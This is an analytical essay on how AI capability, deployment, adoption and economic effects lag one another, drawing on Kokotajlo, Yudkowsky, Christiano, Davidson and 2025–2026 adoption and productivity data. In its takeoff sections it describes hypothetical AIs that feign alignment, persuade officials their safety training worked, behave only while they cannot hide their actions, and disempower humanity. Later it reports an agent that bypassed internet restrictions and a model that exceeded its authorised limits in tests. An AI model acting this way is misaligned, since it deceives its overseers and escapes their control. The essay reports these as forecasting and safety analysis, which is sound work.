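Slow adoption better explains why firms with access to the same tools start using them months or years apart. It probably also explains a good part of the gap between Anthropic's staff, who used AI in 60% of their work, and the wider economy, where people used it in 5.7% of working hours. However, the two figures measure different things, and most jobs suit AI less well than programming does. Evans's explanation is at least as plausible as either of the others for why many people who can open ChatGPT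 at any time rarely do.

These shares will change as the models improve. Once models gain a missing ability, any further delay in using it comes from adoption or from finding the right product. If a model learned to operate a computer reliably tomorrow, the food company's lawyers and security staff would still have to approve it.

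## The view that decisive change can come before economic growth

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks that anyone worried about losing control of AI should date its arrival by the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, and not by world output. That point could come while shops and offices carry on as before. People who expect AI to spread slowly and people who expect it to spread quickly both look for its effects mainly in workplaces.

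Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come before the day an AI seizes power. It could be the day a developer deploys a dangerous system or finishes training it, or it could come years earlier if less advanced AI has already made things go badly wrong. He uses "day" as shorthand for a period in which he expects people to lose influence gradually.

He thinks there is a good chance that the point of no return will come before growth accelerates, but accepts that it could come at the same time or years later.

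### Separate abilities, separate lags

Faster growth and the loss of control would both be effects of what AI can do. Each depends on particular abilities, and each follows those abilities after a delay:

date of faster growth = date of the abilities that raise output + their lag

point of no return = date of the abilities that end human control + their lag

The point of no return and the acceleration of growth coincide only if the abilities behind them arrive at about the same time and the lags are similar, or if the differences happen to cancel out. Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects this. For example, if AI that could greatly speed up growth appears in year 2 and firms need six years to put it to use, growth accelerates in year 8. If AI that could take control appears in year 5 and needs only one year to do so, the point of no return is year 6. That is two years before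 growth accelerates, even though the AI that could take control appeared three years after the AI that could speed up growth.

In some of Kokotajlo's scenarios, AI gains dangerous abilities before it can speed up economic growth. Success in politics or war may take less skill than speeding up the whole economy, and may be possible even when AI is much more expensive to run. A single AI that costs a million dollars a day could guide a political faction, but it would be far too expensive to replace office workers. Destroying civilisation may also be easier than enriching it. Kokotajlo believes that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, but none could accelerate world growth.

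In other scenarios, decisive change comes first because economic growth has longer lags. To raise world output, firms have to design products, test them, build factories and compete with established companies. Taking power can be faster, as when Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. An AI might not need to conquer anything, because its only opponents may be a small group of researchers. It would have to persuade officials that its safety training had worked, and many respected people would probably already be telling them so.

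People could also bring about the point of no return with weaker AI. A company or government that dismissed the risks might use its AI to win the argument about them, or AI persuasion might damage public debate so badly that people could not agree on safety measures. Growth might come late because rival superpowers kept their best AI to themselves. Or research tools might improve so quickly that newer ones could end human control by the time older ones had raised growth above 3% a year.

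Kokotajlo argues that having many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. This is true, but how likely depends on the chance of each scenario, which he does not estimate. With eight independent scenarios, the chance that at least one happens is 8% if each has a 1% chance and 57% if each has a 10% chance. It would also be possible to write a long list of scenarios in which growth comes first.

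### The European conquests

Kokotajlo's main historical comparison is with the European empires. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. The Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and growth in world output did not pick up much until around 1850. In his view, other peoples had passed their point of no return by 1700, before the economic acceleration usually associated with European power.

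A commenter objected that growth was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by about 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, 0.39% a year from 1500 to 1700, and 0.76% a year from 1700 to 1820. World population growth also doubled after 1500, from 0.09% to 0.18% a year. Before industrialisation, a growing population usually meant growing output, so these figures suggest that economic growth sped up before 1700.

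Kokotajlo conceded that the history supported his case less than he had thought. He also agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, because growth should accelerate there first. But he still argued that the outcome was settled before the acceleration became clear. In the figures he used, world output grew by 0.12% a year in 1650 and 0.40% a year in 1700.

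The signal the commenter found also couldn't have warned anyone in Mexico when Cortés landed, because historians reconstructed those growth rates centuries later. Today's statistics are far better, but a change of a few tenths of a percent would still be easy to dismiss as noise.

### Two scenarios that Christiano's test mislabels

Kokotajlo also rejects output as a measure of takeoff speed. Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within one year, and Kokotajlo describes two cases in which this test gives a misleading answer.

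In one scenario, AI earns large profits for years, many developers compete, and accidents alarm the public. But new technology takes several years to affect world output. Before the earlier inventions have spread, someone builds an AI that only pretends to share its developers' aims, and it neutralises its opponents. Annual economic growth then jumps from 3% to 300% without passing through a period of 30% growth. Under the test, this takeoff counts as fast, even though people had years of warning.

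In the other scenario, a government and a technology company take over the country's main computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thinking. It is clever enough to neutralise its opponents but too expensive to transform the economy. Output later doubles over four years before it doubles within a single year, so takeoff counts as slow under the test, even though people lost control near the beginning.

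Kokotajlo prefers to define a slow takeoff by the conditions before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller failures have given warning, whether AI systems differ from one another, whether people understand the risk, whether many projects are competing, and how strange the world has become. He admits that this definition is less precise than one based on a growth rate.

### Yudkowsky's closed economy

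In their 2021 chat, Yudkowsky and Christiano argued about whether AI would raise output much before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky expected world output to stay on trend until then. He cited the regulations and bureaucracy described earlier, and also argued that a leap in one activity barely moves world output, because output is the sum of a huge number of activities, many of which depend on one another. He guessed that even ten times as many programmers would add little, though he was less sure of this.

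His example was a car that can drive itself in 99% of situations, which is almost worthless on ordinary roads but would work in a new, fenced-off city with no other kind of car. Such cities could produce large economic gains, yet nobody builds them. He imagined that the company whose AI ended the world could use the same technology to make a true self-driving car, but that the world would end a few years before regulators approved it. A sufficiently powerful AI would not wait for approval, because it could start its own economy.

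Yudkowsky also expected AI's effects to jump at certain thresholds. In a nuclear reactor, a chain reaction dies out if each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times the size of the last, and grows if it is 1.001 times the size. Similarly, an AI that can hide only 95% of what it does has good reason to behave, because people would catch it, but that reason disappears once it can hide everything. If so, a system just below the threshold might cause no visible harm.

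### Christiano's reply

Christiano thought Yudkowsky was looking at the wrong industries. He thought explosive growth would start with factories, robots, solar panels, semiconductors, mining equipment and power lines, rather than with housing and health care, which are slow to change. In a follow-up discussion a week later, Ajeya Cotra added logistics and hardware and software design, which regulators mostly leave alone and customers rarely see. Christiano found it unlikely that every country would refuse to build such things.

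He also denied that a decisive system could arrive without useful predecessors. If one AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, another could have done it in a month several years earlier, and would have reached that power first.

Profit-seeking developers would therefore leave visible signs. Christiano expected companies such as Google to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, chip production to expand enormously, and the prices of chipmaking inputs to rise sharply. At the time of the discussion, he put annual spending at roughly $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected the total to reach trillions. He guessed that hardware and software would make up 10% to 20% of world output by the time AI took over improving AI. Output of other goods need not rise much, and steel production, for instance, might stay flat while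 new capacity went into computers.

Yudkowsky partly accepted this. He imagined the production of computing power quadrupling from 2.5% of world output. Total output would rise by less than a tenth, but he agreed that such a change could be part of a sudden takeoff. If AI could help with the whole process of making chips without a human bottleneck, industry would matter more than he usually assumed.

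Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding a bet that would separate their views. Christiano concluded that Yudkowsky did not expect anyone to suddenly start earning vast sums, even someone whose AI could end the world. They considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10% in a single year before AI ended the world. Christiano could collect if that growth happened, but Yudkowsky would win only if the world ended first, and then nobody could pay him. Christiano was also not certain of his own position, and Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

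### Davidson's misaligned case

Davidson expects aligned AI to change the economy more slowly than its abilities improve, but he expects misaligned AI's impact to grow faster than its abilities. At first, people decide where to use misaligned AI, and regulation, caution and slow decisions limit its effects. Then the AIs collectively realise that they can disempower humanity, and try to do it. Human decisions about deployment no longer limit AI's impact, which could rise very suddenly even if its abilities had improved gradually.

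Davidson also estimated how much economic warning people would get. He gave about a 15% chance that AI will be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy when it first becomes able to disempower humanity. The $3 trillion excludes AI's contribution to AI research. AI's economic contribution could be this small at that point if its abilities improve within a few years, if firms are slow to adopt it, or if developers prefer improving their best systems to selling them.

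He had several reasons for not going higher. Adding $3 trillion requires automating only about 6% of cognitive tasks, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60%, probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. Developers train AI to do valuable work rather than to take over the world, and people will reorganise their work to benefit from it while trying to guard against a takeover. Even if the leading developers held their systems back, they would sell some easy applications to raise money, and other developers might specialise in selling AI. He also thought AGI was unlikely before 2030, and that AI might already be adding more than $3 trillion by then.

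Davidson calls the 15% especially uncertain. His strongest reason compares 6% with 60%, but the 6% measures how much AI is used and the 60% measures what it can do. If AI could do 60% of cognitive tasks but people used it for less than a tenth of that work, its contribution would stay below $3 trillion. Such limited use would be quite possible after one year, though surprising after ten. His point about 2030 would also no longer be persuasive if AGI came sooner.

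Even in the remaining 85% of cases, growth figures might not give a warning. World output is somewhat above $100 trillion a year, so $3 trillion is less than one ordinary year's growth. If AI's contribution built up to that level over five years, it would add only about half a percentage point to annual growth, which a recession could easily hide.

### Late signals and missing signals

Economic output is almost certainly a late signal of AI capability. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* cites Kokotajlo in warning that economic signs may appear long after dangerous capabilities do. *a slow takeoff might still look fast* argues that the AI-driven part of the economy starts small, so even rapid growth there barely affects total output until AI is close to transforming everything.

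Suppose the AI part of the economy begins at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold a year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output grows by 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. Someone watching only total output would have about a year between the first unusual growth figure and an upheaval, even though AI companies' sales would have been growing tenfold a year from the start. If the AI part only doubled each year, the change would be more gradual, and total growth would take about four years to climb from 4% to 19%.

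Economic output also captures only part of AI's impact. In a podcast by Epoch AI, the Stanford economist Phil Trammell says that "real GDP is not a quantity". Statisticians calculate it by weighting very different goods by their prices, which can hide large changes. If AI makes half of a household's purchases ten times cheaper and other prices stay the same, the same basket costs 55% of what it did. Making that half ten thousand times cheaper would only lower the figure to about 50%.

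A much stronger claim is that there will be no economic signal of any kind before the point of no return. All of the following would have to be true:

- AI systems weaker than the decisive one earn little, even in lightly regulated businesses, or the decisive one follows too soon for their profits to show.
- The developer can pay for the decisive system without spending that outsiders would notice.
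- Investors do not see it coming, so share prices do not move.
- Taking control does not require a visible build-up of factories, robots or weapons.

If today's AI is on the path to a decisive system, the first two conditions have already failed. Anthropic's revenue has grown rapidly, and demand for computing power has raised the price of renting chips. Yudkowsky held a less extreme version of the claim. He allowed that AI programming tools might spread widely and that AI companions might become a $100 billion industry.

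Yudkowsky's remaining argument is that such signals would not show how near the danger was. He thought the decisive system might be an odd prototype outside mainstream investment, as the Wright brothers' aeroplane was outside most transport research. He also noted that the values of Tesla and Bitcoin had soared without much effect on housing or steel. A boom in AI shares could likewise mean that investors foresee a transformation, or merely that they are overexcited. Investors can also react late, and Yudkowsky complained that they had done so with Covid and with the troubles of the Chinese property company Evergrande, which he had read about weeks before prices fell sharply.

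Economic measures are still useful. Revenue, investment and the prices of chips and electricity can move well before output does. Kokotajlo agrees that the share prices of AI companies are a significantly better guide than world output, though still not a great one. Output can also provide confirmation. Davidson expects growth to stay steady or slow down without advanced AI or some other rare breakthrough, so a large acceleration with no other obvious cause would be strong evidence that AI was responsible. Ordinary growth would be much weaker evidence that nothing important was happening, since Yudkowsky expects it right up to the end, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect it for years.

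The early signals depend on someone selling AI or buying the inputs it needs. If a government took over existing computing centres, as in Kokotajlo's second scenario, it could build its system without generating new revenue or a rush for chips. The centres' former customers would notice that they had lost access, but they might not learn why.

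## How long each lag was in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, developers disclosed enough dates and survey organisations repeated enough questions to allow rough estimates of some of the lags between the four curves. The table gives an earlier and a later value for each curve, from months as close together as the records allow.

| Curve | Measure | Earlier value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | METR's 50% time horizon | About 3 hours (GPT-5, August 2025) | About a working week (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
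| Capability | Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| Deployment | Known internal use, then first outside access | 24 February, then 7 April 2026 (Claude Mythos Preview) | By 7 August, then 3 September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Adoption | ChatGPT users | 1 million (2022) | More than 800 million a week (January 2026) |
| Adoption | US firms that used AI for any business function in the past two weeks | About 18% (November 2025) | 22% (July 2026) |
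| Adoption | Firms with revenue above $1 billion that are scaling up AI agents | 27% (2025) | 40% (August 2026) |
| Economic impact | Firms reporting any effect of AI on earnings | 37% (2025) | 37% (August 2026) |

The horizon for GPT-5 comes from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The horizon for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, comes from The Information, as cited in Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. Epoch AI's page *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that model's index score. The number of ChatGPT users comes from OpenAI's January report. The Census Bureau's figures for firms appear in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). The last two rows come from McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (2026).

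METR's time horizon grew about thirteenfold in thirteen months, while the share of US firms using AI rose by about a fifth in eight months. Measuring the length of a lag, however, requires knowing when each curve passed a stated level.

### When a capability begins

The date when AI could first do a given task is often uncertain by about a year. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a time horizon of 12 hours, but Lee notes that the confidence interval is 5 to 66 hours. According to Faisal, the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would take more than 13 months to grow from 5 hours to 66.

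The required reliability matters about as much. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon is almost eleven times the shorter, or about 3.4 doublings. If both horizons grow at the same rate, an analyst who requires 80% success will date the same capability about a year later than one who accepts 50%, and will therefore measure an adoption lag about a year shorter.

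AI's performance on real work suggests even later dates. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on benchmarks with records of how AI performs inside two AI companies. At 80% success, AI could do tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Horizons projected from the Epoch index were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times generally skilled programmers, and a specialist may finish the same task up to ten times faster. The remaining factor of three or four equals six or seven months of progress at METR's rate.

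OpenAI's *Research acceleration* supports the same conclusion. In October 2026, the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so their 50% time horizon on that work was probably close to three hours rather than a working week.

For some kinds of work, the adoption lag has not started because AI can't do the work yet, so a research group that keeps such work for people is not slow to adopt AI. On 20 November 2026, METR published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The tests included tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at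 scoring philosophical arguments.

### From the developer to the public

Claude Mythos Preview reached selected organisations six weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it, but the public never got access to it. The public got a similar level of ability from a later model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is dated 9 June, fifteen weeks after staff first used Mythos Preview. If public access to Fable 5 began that day, the release lag for most of this ability was about fifteen weeks. The lag has not yet ended for the abilities that Fable 5's safeguards block.

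The public record shows only that GPT-6 Astra's release lag was at least 27 days. Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had paused some internal work on the model by 7 August, so staff were using it by then. On 3 September OpenAI began giving a limited set of organisations access, and it promised paying ChatGPT users access within days. The lag was probably longer than 27 days, since a company needs time to test a model before it can judge the risks. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

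OpenAI planned to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. In late September it shelved the release because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI still had the model and could release it later, so the decision stopped the release without reducing capability.

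Internal deployment may also have fallen. After an agent bypassed an internet restriction on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, 2026).

When OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the model's release lag had no end date, so an average over released models would leave it out.

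METR's chart of model horizons, the best-known measure of capability, also leaves out shelved models because it covers only public ones. Between August and October 2026, METR examined internal data at Anthropic, including results from unreleased models. It concluded that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Anthropic's own published figure was 1.7. METR's was higher because it included the unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). thezvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that people who look only at public models could easily miss the acceleration. It is hard for outsiders to tell how far ahead the internal models were, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful.

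If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the release lag is between six and fifteen weeks, the best internal model can do tasks roughly 1.3 to 1.9 times as long as the best released one.

### Tried once, used every week, built into work

Adoption lags last years, and their length depends on which users are counted and how much use qualifies as adoption. Programmers were among the fastest adopters. GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, launched the AI assistant Copilot in June 2022. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a Google report that put adoption among developers at 90% in 2025, and a 2026 survey in which more than 70% said they used AI daily. Even daily use, the stricter measure, reached that level within about four years of Copilot's launch.

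Employees in general were slower. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) cites Gallup figures in which 40% of US employees said they used AI at work in 2025, up from 20% in 2023. The share must have passed a quarter between those surveys, probably one to two years after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. But someone who has tried AI at work a few times may count as a user. People used generative AI for only 5.7% of working hours in August 2025, so the lag to a quarter of working hours had not yet ended.

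Measured by weekly use, the adoption lag varies by population. ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were about a tenth of the world's population. OpenAI reports that nearly one in five Argentines and nearly every young adult in Germany used it weekly. Young Germans had therefore passed a threshold of one-quarter weekly use long before, but Argentina and the world as a whole had not yet reached it.

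Building AI into a firm's routine work is harder than using a chatbot. Appel and colleagues studied businesses that connect Claude to their own software. In 77% of these uses, the business handed the task over to the model, compared with about half of uses in Anthropic's chat product. Price seemed to matter less to these businesses than what the model could do. But for complex work, the model needs information that may be scattered across old databases or known only to employees. Some firms would have to modernise their data and reorganise before they could supply it.

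The share of conversations in which users delegated a whole task to Claude with little discussion rose from 27% to 39% in about eight months. Appel and colleagues could not tell whether this happened because the models had improved or because users had learned to trust them.

The Census Bureau's survey of firms sets a low threshold, counting any use of AI in the past two weeks. If the share of firms using AI keeps rising at the pace of November 2025 to July 2026, it will reach a quarter around the end of 2026, about four years after ChatGPT's launch. If adoption follows an S-curve and every firm eventually uses AI, the share will pass 50% between 2029 and early 2031, six to eight years after the launch. Most of that range comes from rounding in the two survey figures. If many firms never need AI, the date will be later. Counting from ChatGPT's launch is also a choice, because some firms used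 older forms of AI long before 2022.

McKinsey's respondents were further along. By 2025, 27% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, even though agents that could edit and run code had only become common that year. This short lag is less certain than the Census figures because one manager may call a project "scaling" when another would call it a trial.

### From more code to more software

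Software is a good field for tracing AI from use to result because programmers leave a dated record of each step. They save a set of changes as a "commit", submit them for colleagues to review in a "pull request", and publish a finished version as a "release".

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They used public records and confidential Microsoft data to find the week when each developer first used an AI coding tool. They then matched each adopter with a similarly active developer who had never adopted the tool, and measured the matched developer's work exactly one year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have used it privately. The comparison covers 11 weeks before adoption and 30 weeks after it.

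Commits rose by about 40% when developers used tools that suggest code as they type, by 140% when they added agents that work alongside them, and by 180% when they added agents that work alone. The gain became smaller at each later stage.

| Stage | Output after adopting all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
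| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

These figures average each developer's percentage change, and the less active developers in the study gained more, so the figures overstate the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average rise is 55%, but their combined commits rise by only 11%.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gain to the human work between stages, such as reviewing code and deciding what to publish. They model the gain that passes from one stage to the next as:

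gain at next stage = [θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A is the multiple by which AI raises output at the earlier stage. θ is how strongly the next stage depends on that output, and σ is how easily that output can replace human effort. The economists estimate σ at 0.25, so extra code is a poor substitute for a reviewer's time. If θ is 0.5, doubling the amount of code raises output at the next stage by 21%, and ten times as much code raises it by 26%. Beyond that, extra code adds almost nothing unless people also review more or AI takes over the reviewing.

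The economists examined the Apple App Store, Google Play, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge to find out whether people used the additional software. The number of new apps rose from mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome but hardly at all at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by downloads or ratings, did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps did not attract even a modest audience.

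Use may be lagging because people need time to discover good new apps, in which case it will rise later. But if the additional apps are poor, it may never rise. The data can't yet distinguish these explanations and don't cover software that firms build for their own use. The figure for releases is less certain than the others because it covers only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adopting AI.

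*Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates a far smaller gain in coding. The study trained a program to recognise AI-written functions (short blocks of code) in more than 30 million commits. It estimates that AI writes 29% of functions in the programming language Python in the United States, and that this has raised quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. Neither 3.6% nor 180% can serve as a general figure for AI's effect on programming, because the methods and groups of developers differ so much.

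### Ten months at one company

He et al. observed the delay inside a single firm. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output of pull requests within twelve months. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

Developers began using AI in different months, so the researchers compared each person's output before and after starting. They subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. This removes the effect of anything that happened to everyone, such as the new target, but not the effect of developers choosing when to start and how much to use AI.

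The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Little changed when the officer announced the target. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, reached about 1.5 times its old level after three months, and doubled after roughly nine. The effect lag at this company was therefore close to zero for a small gain and about nine months for a doubling.

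How much of the increase AI caused is less clear. The researchers' preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 in April 2026, after allowing for other reasons output was rising across the company. Two stricter methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average gains of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

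The researchers also could not tell whether developers had improved with practice or the models had improved. Three new models came out during the study, while use was growing quickly. The researchers tested for the effect of an imaginary model release in August 2025 and found one as large as those of the real releases.

The additional work seems to have been substantive. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and new features and bug fixes increased more than routine maintenance. Longer working hours explain at most a fifth of the gain.

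Much of the strain fell on code review. The number of pull requests company-wide roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories started since 2022, but by only about 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

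The share of changes the company had to undo did not rise, which is some evidence against a sudden fall in quality but does not show that customers got twice as much from the software. Spending on Claude Code, the company's main AI tool, also rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Because the company was unusually keen on AI, He and colleagues regard its results as closer to an upper limit than to an industry average.

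### Which lags have a length

These estimates come from different groups of users, so adding them together would not give the total time from invention to effect.

| Lag | Start and end | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Release, selected users | First staff use of Mythos Preview to partner access | 6 weeks |
| Release, public | First staff use of Mythos Preview to Claude Fable 5 | About 15 weeks |
| Release, first outsiders | Known staff use of GPT-6 Astra to first outside access | At least 27 days |
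| Adoption, US employees | ChatGPT's launch to a quarter using AI at work | 1 to 2 years |
| Adoption, US firms | ChatGPT's launch to a quarter using AI | About 4 years, if the recent pace continues |
| Adoption, US firms | ChatGPT's launch to half using AI | 6 to 8 years, by extrapolation |
| Effect, one software company | A developer's first use to twice as many pull requests | About 9 months |
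| Effect, new apps | First widely available coding agents to greater use of new apps | More than a year, and unfinished |

The release lag is a small part of the delay before an ordinary firm adopts a new model. If a developer held back every model for another three months, that would add less than a tenth to a four-year adoption lag. Release lags matter far more to an attacker or defender who would use a model on the day it came out.

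The lag between adoption and higher earnings can't be estimated yet. In McKinsey's survey, the share of large firms (those with revenue above $1 billion) scaling up agents rose by 13 percentage points in a year to 40%, while the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37%. The newer adopters may need more than a year to see a result. They may also have passed their savings on to customers through lower prices, in which case earnings might never show the benefit. The two percentages may not describe the same group, since the 40% covers only large firms. To measure the lag, McKinsey would have to follow individual firms from the year they began scaling up agents.

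The effect lag for national output has also not ended. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reported no economy-wide effects in 2026, more than three years after ChatGPT's launch. Strategic effects have no agreed unit of measurement, so no general lag can be calculated for them.

Even the adoption lags in the table are less useful than they seem, because the Census Bureau asks whether a firm uses AI, not which of AI's abilities it uses. A firm that uses GPT-6 Astra only to draft emails counts as an adopter, although GPT-4 could already do that in 2023.

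## Whether AI research adopts AI before the rest of the economy

The companies that build AI also use it to write code, run experiments and analyse results for their next models. If their adoption lag is close to zero, progress in capability could speed up while hospitals and insurers are still deciding what to buy.

### Why the lag should be short inside a developer

A developer using its own model avoids most of the steps that delay adoption at an ordinary firm, and its staff don't have to wait for a release. Anthropic's employees began using Mythos Preview six weeks before any outside organisation, and they didn't have to negotiate with a supplier, persuade a purchasing department or obtain a licence.

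Researchers who use a model at an AI company work alongside the people who build it, and are often the same people. If the model keeps failing at a research task, they can help train the next version to do it better, whereas a bank with a similar problem depends on the developer deciding that it is worth fixing.

Much of the work in AI research is easy to check. A program runs or crashes, and a small training experiment may produce a score within hours. Researchers can quickly discard bad output, and developers can use the results to train the next model. A lawyer, by contrast, may not find out for years whether a contract was well drafted.

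An AI developer also has more to gain from saving its programmers' time than other companies do. A food company gets cheaper software, whereas an AI developer gets a better model sooner and can use it to save more time on the next one.

Davidson inferred from some of these reasons, mainly lighter regulation and the developers' incentives, that AI's impact within AI research will track its capability fairly closely. He expected deployment in the wider economy to lag well behind. He also expected AI to automate 20% of AI research before it could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks in general, so his forecast depends on which starting point is used. He gave a 50% chance that AI would go from automating 20% to 100% of all cognitive tasks in under three years, but only about 30% for the same rise in AI research, because that period starts earlier.

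*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, relies on the same premise. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, trains models to be good at AI research and uses them on its own research first. By early 2026 the models speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by 50%. A year later OpenBrain keeps a stronger model to itself, so it is the most important adopter of AI in the story as well as the developer.

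There is good evidence that the lag is short. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October 2026, and by October its staff were reporting large gains from the most capable one. No one outside the company could use these models yet. Programmers at ordinary firms have also taken up AI quickly, so part of AI developers' head start is shared by software in general, but only the developers have early access to new models.

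Internal use can still face obstacles. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI delayed its own adoption when it paused tool use by its most capable models for safety reasons.

### What automating part of the work is worth

Heavy use of AI need not make research much faster. If AI does a share f of the work in no time, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f)

Automating 20% of the work makes it 1.25 times as fast, 40% makes it 1.67 times as fast, and 90% makes it 10 times as fast. Most of the gain comes from automating the last portions of the work, because the remaining human work limits the overall speed.

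The formula assumes that people move to whatever work is left. Suppose ten researchers each do a tenth of a project at the same time, and AI takes over the work of four. If those four have nothing else to do, the project takes as long as before. If all ten share the remaining 60% of the work, the project takes 60% of the time, which is the 1.67-fold speedup in the formula.

Davidson's estimates are slightly higher. He thought automating 20% of the cognitive tasks in AI research would speed up progress about 1.3 times, and automating 40% about 1.8 times. Gains can exceed the formula's prediction when one kind of work can partly replace another. For example, a team with unlimited programming help might test twenty crude ideas instead of thinking hard about which three to test.

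Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a more general limit for the case where AI labour is unlimited:

greatest speed-up of research effort = 1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

Here σ measures how easily tasks substitute for one another. When σ is zero, the simple formula gives the limit. Davidson's two estimates fit a σ of about 0.15. Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 raises the limit at 40% automation to 3.7. Nobody has measured σ precisely for AI research, and its value determines whether the gain is modest or very large.

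However, the need for computing power limits how much AI can speed up AI research. If a ten-week project consists of six weeks of human work and four weeks of waiting for experiments to run on chips, AI can shorten only the six weeks of human work.

| Share of human work automated | Simple formula | Davidson's estimate | With four weeks of waiting in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 | 1.3 | 1.14 |
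| 40% | 1.67 | 1.8 | 1.32 |
| 90% | 10 | None given | 2.2 |
| 100% | No limit | None given | 2.5 |

Better planning would relax this limit by reducing the number of experiments researchers need. But AI systems doing research also need chips to run on, which the company might otherwise have used for experiments.

Analysts disagree widely about how much faster staff must work to double the overall rate of progress. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would require gains "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than those it observed, or about fortyfold. Redwood puts the requirement at about fivefold, and thinks the AI Futures Project's model implies about eightfold. In the ten-week project, people who worked five times as fast would finish it 1.9 times as fast, which is close to Redwood's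 figure. If waiting took up half the time, no increase in human speed could more than double the pace.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI report

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its code that Claude writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put this at over 80% of merged code (code accepted into the company's main programs) in May 2026, and its stock-market filing put it at over 90% in September. Both are the company's own counts, and neither shows who decided what to build or how long people spent instructing Claude and checking its work.

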